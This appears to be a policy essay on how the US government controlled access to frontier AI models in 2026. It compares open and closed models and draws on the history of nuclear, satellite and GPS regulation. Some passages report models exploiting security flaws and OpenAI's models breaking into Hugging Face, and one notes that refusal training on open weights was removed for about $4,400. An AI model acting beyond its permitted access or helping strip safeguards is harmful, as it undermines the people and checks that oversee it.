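At the start of August, the administration finished the framework that the June executive order required. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the tests or the date when companies would start using the framework. Officials went through it with staff from the big technology companies on 4 August. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted it published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the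 preview. If only the large developers know what the government tests for, they can prepare for the review while newer rivals have to guess what it covers. Conner wrote in October that it was also unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing their models with other governments.

Three people familiar with the policy told Politico that it covers the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Open models were less capable than the best closed ones at the time, which may explain the exemption. It is still a strange choice, because the government can have a hosted model switched off later, but nobody can recall an open model after release. Washington also has less power over open models, since export rules mostly exempt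 published weights and several of the strongest open models come from China.

### How later models reached the market

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented later case. The company submitted it for government review under the framework before launching it on 3 September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, how the review worked. He called it the standard testing process and a very good partnership, but declined to explain further because he did not want to misstate the details.

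Astra was the first OpenAI model to cross the company's critical threshold for hacking, meaning that under the right conditions it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without human supervision. OpenAI sold it first to a limited set of business customers and said that other paying users would have it within days, in a version that refuses advanced hacking tasks. Officials had asked for GPT-5.6, a weaker model, to be previewed only to approved customers. Either officials had become more comfortable with OpenAI's safeguards, or the new framework had moved their scrutiny to before launch, when the public cannot see it. OpenAI also delayed Astra for its own reasons after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay the government caused.

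Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, to the general public in November. It is not publicly known whether or how the government cleared them. Both companies had committed to sharing important models before release, so some form of review is likely. No export order is known to have followed either launch.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government when Lutnick's letter arrived. In February Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, after Amodei refused to drop his concerns that the military could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage what they sell, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

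On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic were illegal. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example" of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no articulable reason to think that it would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). She also called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). Anthropic still had another case pending in the federal appeals court in Washington over a different rule, and the Pentagon affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

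The Pentagon case concerned government purchasing, so it did not restrict an ordinary firm's access to Claude, and Judge Lin did not decide whether the Commerce Department may control hosted models. But she examined a national security claim and rejected it, which should make officials more careful about their evidence next time. The case also makes retaliation a plausible but unproven partial motive for the June order. If hostility to one company drove the order, other developers are less likely to face a similar one. However, OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that the concern about hacking extended beyond the quarrel with Anthropic.

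### The request about cryptography research

The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). On 5 December the two companies announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* named no algorithms and did not include a commitment to pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

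The request concerned research rather than sales, so it did not require customers to get permission. But the models that found the weaknesses may become products within months, and officials now have a specific reason to examine them before release. In June a reported refusal led to a binding order within about a day. If the companies did decline to pause this time and no order follows, that would suggest that officials do not routinely turn requests into binding orders.

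### A licensing system or a single emergency

The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system, and people who disagree with it about much else share that view. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, who said the country had been under an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, without consistent rules. The best evidence for the argument is Kessler's answer in July when asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. He said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the executive order's process.

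Anthropic no longer needed a licence once the controls ended, but it wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more of its partners, including foreign ones.

The other reading is that the June order was an emergency measure. The government acted on a specific report about one model and withdrew the order once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. If the government had applied the same standard consistently, it would have kept Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra off the market too, since no developer claims its safeguards are perfect. A White House official has denied to CNBC that the administration approves private companies' releases, and OpenAI called its own restraint voluntary.

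| Model | What the government did | Legal force | When ordinary businesses could buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required licences for foreign users, 12 to 30 June | Binding | 9 to 12 June, and from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | The same, with approved customers exempt from 26 June | Binding until 30 June | Not on general sale |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | Request | After the go-ahead reported on 8 July |
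| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed it before launch | Voluntary framework | September |
| Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Not publicly known | No known order | November |

Most of this record fits both readings, because a developer that submits its model for fear of an export order behaves just like one that submits it out of goodwill. Refusals would distinguish the two readings, and the only well-reported refusal, Anthropic's in June, ended in an order. That favours the de facto licensing reading, but only modestly, because it is a single case and the administration already disliked the company.

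The arrangement since August looks more like an informal veto than a licence. Developers show the government their strongest models, which go on sale unless officials object. Under the definitions used for forecasting, the market for hosted models has been open to ordinary businesses since 1 July, because no binding rule is known to require approval. Its openness is less secure than in May, when few people expected the Commerce Department to claim the power to close the market.

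A lack of further published orders does not show that none were issued, because BIS sends is-informed letters confidentially. The June letter became public because customers lost a product they were using, Anthropic explained why, and Bloomberg obtained a copy. An order against an unreleased model would disrupt no customers, and the developer might only announce a later launch date. A forecasting question that counts only published orders could therefore miss the cases where the government's control was most effective.

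### Rasser's proposal for a review agency

Rasser thinks the June episode went wrong because officials could only do nothing or shut the models down. He proposes a security review agency, created by statute, with emergency powers designed for AI and a single process for every developer. The agency would have enough money and staff to do its own testing, safeguards against capture by industry, and eventually agreements under which allies recognise each other's reviews. With a range of remedies, such an agency might have given Anthropic a few days to correct the weakness while Fable 5 stayed on sale, or restricted only the hacking functions.

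The usual objection to such an agency is that the companies it regulates would come to control it. Rasser replies that the present system is more vulnerable to this, because in June one company's unverified claim about another company's product led to a worldwide shutdown. The Center for American Progress wants similar protections for any temporary power to restrict models, including mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic itself said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process.

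A statute would make the government's power easier to challenge, but it could also make officials more willing to use that power, since they would no longer have to stretch export law. A new agency would not automatically end the Commerce Department's existing powers, so unless Congress also barred the department from controlling hosted models by letter, an impatient administration could bypass the agency's reviewers.

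Independence would be hard to secure. Early in November the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). The bills before Congress would put the new regulator in the same department. Its reviewers could face the same request unless the law protected them from it, for example by fixing the director's term and requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it blocks a model.

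## Whether the best models have close substitutes

All three positions depend on how easily customers can replace a leading model. A duty to serve makes most sense if customers have no substitute, and licensing is workable only while few companies have a dangerous capability. If many suppliers offer similar models, both arguments weaken and the argument for leaving access to the market grows stronger.

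A business and a hacker look for different things in a substitute, though. An insurer wants a model that handles claims reliably, from a supplier its lawyers will accept. A hacker wants one that can write a working attack and won't refuse to. A rival American model may suit the insurer but be useless to the hacker, because it has similar safeguards and its developer answers to the same government. A Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed may suit the hacker but be unacceptable to the insurer.

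### How many months open models trail

Researchers usually compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones by giving both the same tests. The lag is the time between the release of a new open model and the release of the first closed model that scored as high. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind. The average lag from January to late May 2026 was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives about three months for October 2025.

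Open-weight models lag further behind closed ones in tests of hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and in simulated company networks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In the networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

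The measured lag of open models depends as much on the choice of test as on the date. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

| Measured by | Date | What the models did | Lag of open models |
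|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

Each group used different tests, so these figures do not show a clear trend. Extrapolating from a single test is even riskier. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a line to the scores on one benchmark and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Doubleword doubted the result and checked 17 more benchmarks. In mid-October, seven weeks before that date, Epoch still measured a lag of six to seven months on hacking.

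Some estimates put China much further behind. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites leading Chinese AI founders who think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind. The founders may be judging China's capacity to build the next generation of models, which test scores for current models do not measure. They also have a reason to sound pessimistic if they want more state support.

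### Why a short lag can hide a large gap

A lag in months measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current level, but it doesn't measure how far closed models have advanced since. Epoch's four-month lag corresponds to about 8 points on its index, the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows the same problem on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, only 3.4 months after the first closed model reached that level, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60.

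The difference matters most on tasks where partial success is useless. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 averaged 32.2% and the leading US models 76.2% on a score that gives credit for each stage of an attack. On the final stage, which gives the attacker full control, the US models succeeded with 20 of the 41 flaws and Kimi K3 with none. In a simulated break-in of 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, although it finished the attack once in ten attempts.

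An insurer that needs letters sorted would not notice this gap, because both models have long been good enough for that. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and office tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. But the average lag is a poor guide to how long a customer with an unusually hard task must wait for a substitute.

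Even a large gap between models can close quickly. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Epoch found similar evidence in its October tests. GLM-5.3 took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each.

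The closed models' advantage is also smaller for an attacker than the scores suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards for the test. The versions sold to the public refuse much of this work, whereas Kimi K3 helped without refusing. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model more useful if it complies.

### The price of the same work

AISI also compared the costs of paired models on tasks that both solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released about five months later, cost $0.28, or about 98% less. The drop was smaller for the other pair, from $15.17 with Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2 four months later.

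Both comparisons use the developers' advertised prices, and the tasks were by definition easy for the models. V4-Pro did worse in the simulated networks than a less capable Anthropic model seven months older, so its low price doesn't make it good value for someone who needs to complete a long attack or a long, delicate business process. The low prices may not last. Two House committee chairmen argue that Chinese developers are losing a lot of money and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing power.

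### Market shares and switching

If cheap models are good substitutes for expensive ones, customers should be leaving the expensive ones. Whether they are depends on whether one counts tokens or spending. Chinese models account for a reported 46% of the tokens that US developers use on platforms such as OpenRouter, up from 4.5% in early 2025, according to SamSearch, a site for government contractors. But Menlo Ventures found that three companies received 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025.

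Both figures can be right. OpenRouter lets developers reach many companies' models through one connection, so it attracts people who like to switch, while large companies tend to sign contracts with a few suppliers. Shares of tokens and shares of spending can also differ widely. If developers bought 46% of their tokens from Chinese models at a tenth of the American price, those models would receive only about 8% of the spending. Token counts show how much routine work has moved, while spending shows where customers still think the best models are worth paying for, which is closer to what a utility regulator would want to know.

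A firm that switches models usually still depends on the large cloud companies, because it rents its chips from one of them. Narechania's *Understanding market concentration in the AI supply chain* finds concentration at every layer.

A congressional investigation produced evidence on how fast firms can switch models. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report by their Republican chairmen on American companies' use of Chinese models. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, told the committees that its engineers had put 25 families of Chinese models to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in running costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company estimated that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six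 months, but that it could switch models in most other uses almost immediately.

The six-month estimate comes only from DoorDash, which had an interest in telling Congress that it did not depend on China. But six months is longer than some of the measured lags, so a deeply embedded customer may need more time to leave its supplier than a rival needs to match that supplier. When the export order of June 2026 made Fable 5 unavailable for 18 days, such a customer would have had to wait because it could not have switched in that time.

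### American firms on Chinese models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The top American one placed tenth in the ranking that the chairmen consulted, behind six Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for a support assistant that handles some 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's models.

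The chairmen compare this with Huawei, whose cheap telephone equipment spread through rural America until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme of open models and a list of ingredients for AI products. The Department of Homeland Security had banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

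Under the proposal, an insurer with no federal contracts could keep using Qwen, but one that processes claims for a government health programme might have to stop. It would first have to find out which models it was using. Anysphere's customers learned which model Cursor's was built on only when an independent developer worked it out. The list of ingredients is meant to give customers this information, though it would depend on suppliers being honest.

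A ban on Chinese models would leave American customers with fewer substitutes for American ones, which would strengthen the argument for a duty to serve, though it would not itself impose a permission requirement on American models. The administration has discussed going further. OODA Loop's *China’s ‘AI for All’ Offensive Defies US Containment Playbook* quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying the US could sanction foreign models found to be stealing American intellectual property, and suggesting it could put pressure on companies that use Chinese AI.

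### Beijing's own controls

Beijing could cut off foreign access to Chinese models before Washington does. In July, China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The options went as far as forbidding public release. By August, Cheung and Wang saw Beijing converging on a tiered system, in which developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China.

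On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that developers have already made public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models.

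Many American firms that accept a downloaded Chinese model would refuse a hosted one. Airbnb runs Qwen on American servers, so its customer data doesn't have to go to China and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. If Beijing kept the best new weights at home and allowed only hosted access, Airbnb could still use the models, but it would have to send its customers' messages to a Chinese company and trust the Chinese government to keep the service running.

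Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers have predicted such a closure since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, yet Chinese developers keep publishing weights. Openness wins them users abroad whom they lack the chips to serve. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* predicts a mixture of open and closed models, and some Chinese laboratories had already begun to withhold their newest weights by April. The simplified licensing in the draft fits that prediction better than it fits a general ban.

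### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can filter requests and ban accounts on a model it hosts, but not on copies that others run from public weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. The House chairmen report that doing this to Zhipu's newest open model cost an estimated $4,400 and lowered its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

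Copies also spread under other names. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Deleting the original would not remove any of these.

Officials still have some control over who can run the largest open models, because these need specialised hardware that most users rent from a few cloud companies. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work after a model is published if they apply at the right chokepoints. Hardware is an obvious chokepoint but a temporary one. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

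The same permanence helps protect customers from losing access. Neither Beijing nor Washington can withdraw a model that a firm has already copied, although Washington could make it illegal to use. But the firm's copy becomes outdated as newer models come out, and nobody has to give the firm the next one.

### What distillation does to the lag

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, costs much less than discovering how to produce such answers, so it shortens the lag. In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had done this on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. The developers used false accounts and networks of intermediary computers to conceal it.

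It is less certain how much of the catching up is due to distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks when Kimi K3 appeared in July, so Moonshot had little time to collect them, though it could have used earlier Anthropic models for longer. The chairmen also cite a press report that American data-labelling firms sell Chinese laboratories about $500 million of training data a year, which is a legal way to get some of the same knowledge.

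Distillation can teach a model only what is in the stronger model's answers. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 is good at general work but poor at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This is plausible but cannot be the full explanation, because Zhipu's next model was much better at hacking despite facing the same filters. Zhipu must have acquired the skill some other way, perhaps through its own training on programming problems.

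A follower that relies on distillation also cannot start until the leader sells access to its model, so rivals cannot copy a model while a developer or government holds it back from general sale. Vetted access, as with Mythos, keeps the model from most would-be copiers altogether. Restrictions on access can therefore lengthen the lag that officials cite to justify them, and rivals without the chips to train on the outputs they collect fall further behind. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies on 16 November, according to CNAS, and the rule could add to this effect.

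### What the measurements imply for each regime

For routine business work, the evidence is against a duty to serve, because several suppliers can do the work, its price has fallen sharply, and most customers can probably switch suppliers quickly. The argument for utility access is stronger for the hardest tasks, where open models trail by eight months or more on tests their developers have not seen. The most useful measurement would be the share of tasks businesses pay for that only one supplier's model does well enough. If that share stayed large for a year while the leader raised prices without losing customers, a duty to serve customers with the newest models would be much easier to defend.

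Requiring a licence to use a model's hacking abilities currently gives defenders perhaps four to seven months before a comparable open model appears. Browser makers can do a lot in that time, but water plant operators can do much less. If the lag on dangerous tasks fell to a month or two, licensing would burden American customers while barely delaying attackers. If the lag grew beyond a year, for instance because Beijing stopped the open release of China's strongest models, licensing would be considerably more useful. AISI's figures cover only hacking, so measuring the lag in biology, where defenders need years, could change the case for licensing more than any new hacking score.

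Today's figures best support the open-market outcome, but much of the competition in that market comes from Chinese developers whose weights two governments are considering restricting. A forecaster should watch whether the next leading Chinese models are released with downloadable weights, and whether an American open model rises from tenth place. If neither happens, customers will have to rely on competition among the few American developers of closed models.

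If licensing worked, the case for a licensed utility would be stronger, because approved developers would face fewer copies of their models and customers they refused would have fewer alternatives. To test this, researchers could compare how far other models lagged behind the best ones on ordinary business tasks before and after a licensing law took effect.

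## Nuclear energy, satellites and encryption: technologies that began under state control

American officials weighed security against the availability of foreign substitutes long before AI. Nuclear power, satellites and strong encryption all began in government hands or on the list of controlled weapons, and the US government later gave up some of its control over each. It usually did so when foreign suppliers were catching up and American companies wanted to sell. It tightened control twice, each time after an incident abroad.

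### Nuclear fuel and nuclear electricity

A year after Hiroshima, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put almost all nuclear technology in the United States under state ownership. It created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and made it the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, along with every plant that could make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private researchers who lawfully produced either material had to hand over ownership in return for compensation. Companies could still mine uranium, but they needed a licence to sell the ore. The AEC could lend material to laboratories and hospitals in amounts too small for a weapon, and take it back from anyone who handled it carelessly.

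Eight years later Congress let private companies own reactors. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), an official history, attributes the change mainly to foreign rivalry. Forecasters expected the country to need atomic power eventually, but not soon. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop it first, and one commissioner warned in 1953 that countries in need of energy would move closer to the Soviet Union if that happened. Companies also wanted the change, and told Congress that year that they could make no progress while secrecy rules kept technical data from them.

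The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* ended the government's monopoly on that data and let private companies run reactors if they obtained a permit to build and then a licence to operate. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to the companies. By August 1955 five companies or groups had announced plans to build, but most utilities held off because nuclear stations were certain to cost more than coal or oil ones. Some members of Congress wanted the government to build six pilot plants itself, but their bill narrowly failed in 1956.

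Private ownership of the fuel came a decade after private ownership of reactors. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, said government ownership was no longer appropriate for a growing civilian industry. The *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* preserved the AEC's powers to regulate the materials and impose safeguards on exports, so the fuel moved from state ownership to licensed access. The government kept its uranium enrichment business until 1998, when it sold the company to investors.

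Electricity from the same reactors came under different rules. The 1954 Act left federal and state regulation of power sales unchanged, so the AEC regulated a nuclear station's safety while a state commission regulated the utility's prices and its duty to supply local households. The Supreme Court confirmed this division in 1983, when it let California refuse new reactors until the federal government had a way to dispose of their waste. The Court allowed this because the state was acting on economic grounds and had left radiation safety to the federal government.

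By the two tests, this made nuclear power a licensed utility. The combination worked because the licence covered the dangerous material, while the duty to serve covered the electricity. The material stayed with the licence holder, and customers received the same electricity they would get from a coal plant, which can't be made into a bomb. This arrangement has loosened since the late 1990s, when some states opened their electricity markets to competition. Many reactors there now belong to companies that sell power wholesale, and the local distributor has the duty to serve households.

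International rules made nuclear materials harder to export. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and suppliers promised to export fissile material only under inspection. The treaty also promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, which gave them something close to a claim to be served. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in May 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries began meeting in London the next year and published common rules in 1978, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That year Congress also made most American nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities. The new rules did not change the sale of electricity to American households.

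The AEC's history also bears on where to put an AI regulator. The agency had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Walker and Wellock think this gradually destroyed public confidence in its safety work. In 1956, for example, it approved an experimental reactor on Lake Erie despite the reservations of its own safety advisers. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave licensing to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI bills of 2026 would put their regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

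### Satellite images and the licensed utility that had no customers

Satellite imaging is the closest historical match for hosted AI because the operator keeps the satellite and sells the images, and the government can order the operator to stop. NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and for 12 years the US government ran the only American system that sold images of land to the public.

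Congress tried to move this service into private hands with the *Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act of 1984*, which required a licence to operate a private system and obliged every licence holder to sell its raw images to all buyers on equal terms. The act met both tests, so imaging became a licensed utility. An operator had to publish its offers in advance and could give volume discounts only as large as the costs it saved. It could not sell raw images exclusively to one buyer, such as a grain trader who wanted sole access to pictures of Soviet wheat fields. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide on an application and could not refuse one to protect an existing operator from competition.

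Nobody built a private satellite under the 1984 Act, and the licensing agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), counts no private systems in existence in 1992. The duty to serve may have discouraged investors, since the first or only buyer of a picture will often pay the most for it. But Congress doubted in the Act itself that companies could finance a complete system, given the cost and risk. The Act's failure is therefore weak evidence against a duty to serve in a market that already has profitable sellers.

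The *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* repealed the earlier law. Congress put Landsat back under government management after finding that the price of its images had kept scientists from using them. Private operators still needed a licence, but they now had to sell images on equal terms only if the images came from systems with substantial government funding or the Commerce Department designated them. Operators also had to offer any government images of its own territory on reasonable terms. With these exceptions, access to images was now governed by licensing. The Act also protected operators better, because Commerce now had to ask a federal court to suspend or end a licence, which it could previously do by notice. Anthropic had no such protection when it received Lutnick's letter.

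At first the government granted few licences. Reason's *Pix in Space* (1994) reports that the Bush administration granted one and that the CIA then blocked others early in the Clinton years, fearing that terrorists or hostile governments would buy the pictures. Several agencies suggested allowing no private industry at all. Most lawmakers and industry analysts pointed out that customers could already buy from foreign sellers such as France's SPOT. President Clinton settled the dispute with a directive in March 1994. According to the White House fact sheet, *Foreign Access To Remote Sensing Space Capabilities*, the government would presume in favour of a licence if comparable systems were on sale or planned anywhere in the world. In exchange, operators had to accept that the Commerce Department could limit what they photographed or sold during a security crisis, a power known as *shutter control*.

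After the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency also kept images of the country off the market by buying exclusive rights to them from Space Imaging, which operated the sharpest commercial satellite. The 1984 Act would have allowed an exclusive deal only on security grounds, but by 2001 the operator was free to sell to one customer. A government could do the same with AI by buying all of a developer's early capacity. Businesses would lose access to the model, but the market would still count as open because the developer had chosen its customer freely.

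### The 2020 rule on foreign competitors

By 2020 the limits on American imaging companies were mainly helping their foreign competitors. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) gives the example of radar satellites, which can take images through cloud. American operators could not sell images sharper than half a metre, while foreign companies sold 24-centimetre images. More than 40 other countries had imaging satellites, and NOAA thought strict American rules had arguably pushed some companies to set up abroad.

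NOAA first proposed to sort satellites by the risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost every commercial system would count as high-risk. The final rule sorts them by what other sellers already offer:

| Tier | Who else offers similar images | What the licence allows the government to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sellers outside US licensing, such as foreign companies | Apply only the conditions required by statute; no shutter control |
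| 2 | Only other US licence holders | Use shutter control, and restrict pictures of other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as tier 2, plus temporary conditions, normally for one year and at most three unless a cabinet secretary asks for more |

A satellite can move to tier 1 as soon as a foreign seller offers the same images. NOAA reasoned that limiting an American company protects nobody if the same image is on sale in another country, so the military has to adapt to the images rather than suppress them. NOAA lifted many of the temporary conditions on tier 3 systems in August 2023 (Breaking Defense, 2023). The 2020 rules were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026.

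A similar rule for hosted models would have short-lived effects. A new American model with unmatched hacking skills would start in tier 3, but if recent lags held, a downloadable Chinese model would match it within months. The rule would then free the American model from almost all conditions. Supporters of licensing could object that the American model could still do harm if it were easier to use than the Chinese one. Under NOAA's rule, the Defense and State departments can address this kind of concern by recommending a stricter tier than the market comparison suggests.

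### Communications satellites and the two departments

Communications satellites were on the State Department's munitions list alongside missiles. Manufacturers preferred the Commerce Department's list, because Commerce had to weigh economic interests along with security, worked to deadlines and explained its refusals, while State could ignore commercial interests altogether. *Export Controls* (Schinasi, 1998), testimony from what is now the Government Accountability Office, describes a long contest between the two departments over the satellites.

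In 1990 the president ordered the State Department to give up control of items with both civilian and military uses unless significant security interests were at stake, so that American controls would match those of its allies. State transferred some satellites to the Commerce Department in October 1992 and kept those with any of nine sensitive features, such as resistance to jamming. When the United States imposed missile sanctions on China in 1993, it blocked exports of the satellites on State's list but permitted those on Commerce's. Manufacturers pressed for the rest to be transferred. The secretary of state refused in October 1995, and Commerce appealed to President Clinton, who transferred them all in March 1996. The rules took effect that autumn, with extra controls to satisfy the Defense and State departments.

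Congress reversed the decision two years later. In 1998 Americans learned that two manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, might have helped China, without permission, to analyse a failed launch of one of their satellites. China's military could have used the same knowledge to improve its missiles. According to Arms Control Today's *Congress Returns Export Control Over Satellites to State Department*, the incident predated the 1996 transfer, but critics of Clinton's China policy used it against him. Clinton signed the annual defence bill that October, though he complained about its satellite provisions. The State Department regained control on 15 March 1999, including over the satellites it had lost in 1992, as the Commerce Department noted.

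Neither department had ever refused a licence for a satellite launch, according to Schinasi. Manufacturers' complaints were about delays, conditions and sanctions. RCR Wireless' *Satellite export may shift back to Commerce* reports that overseas sales fell from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999. A 40% fall in one year is weak evidence of a trend when a few expensive satellites make up the total. The drop still gave the industry an argument against the transfer, and in 2000 members of both parties introduced a bill to undo it.

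Congress did not restore the president's power to move the satellites until January 2013, and it kept a ban on exports to China. A May 2014 rule moved control of most of them from State to Commerce, but State kept those with classified components. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule by arguing that the government should concentrate on the technologies and destinations of greatest concern.

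The results of the two tests did not change during this period. An American manufacturer needed an export licence under either department, and nobody required it to sell to anyone. The transfers changed how hard a licence was to get, so a forecasting question only about whether permission was required would not have covered anything the companies fought over.

### GPS

The Global Positioning System began as a US military project, and the government still owns its satellites. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. President Reagan then promised civilians free access to GPS once it was ready. From 1990 the Pentagon deliberately degraded the public signal, so civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres while military receivers stayed accurate.

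The US military's deliberate degradation of the civilian GPS signal lost its purpose because surveyors, coastguards and others learned to correct the errors by measuring them with a receiver at a known position. The military also learned to deny the signal in a chosen region during a war. In 1996 President Clinton announced that the degradation would end within ten years. He ended it on 1 May 2000, when Europe was also planning its own satellite system, and civilian accuracy immediately improved about tenfold.

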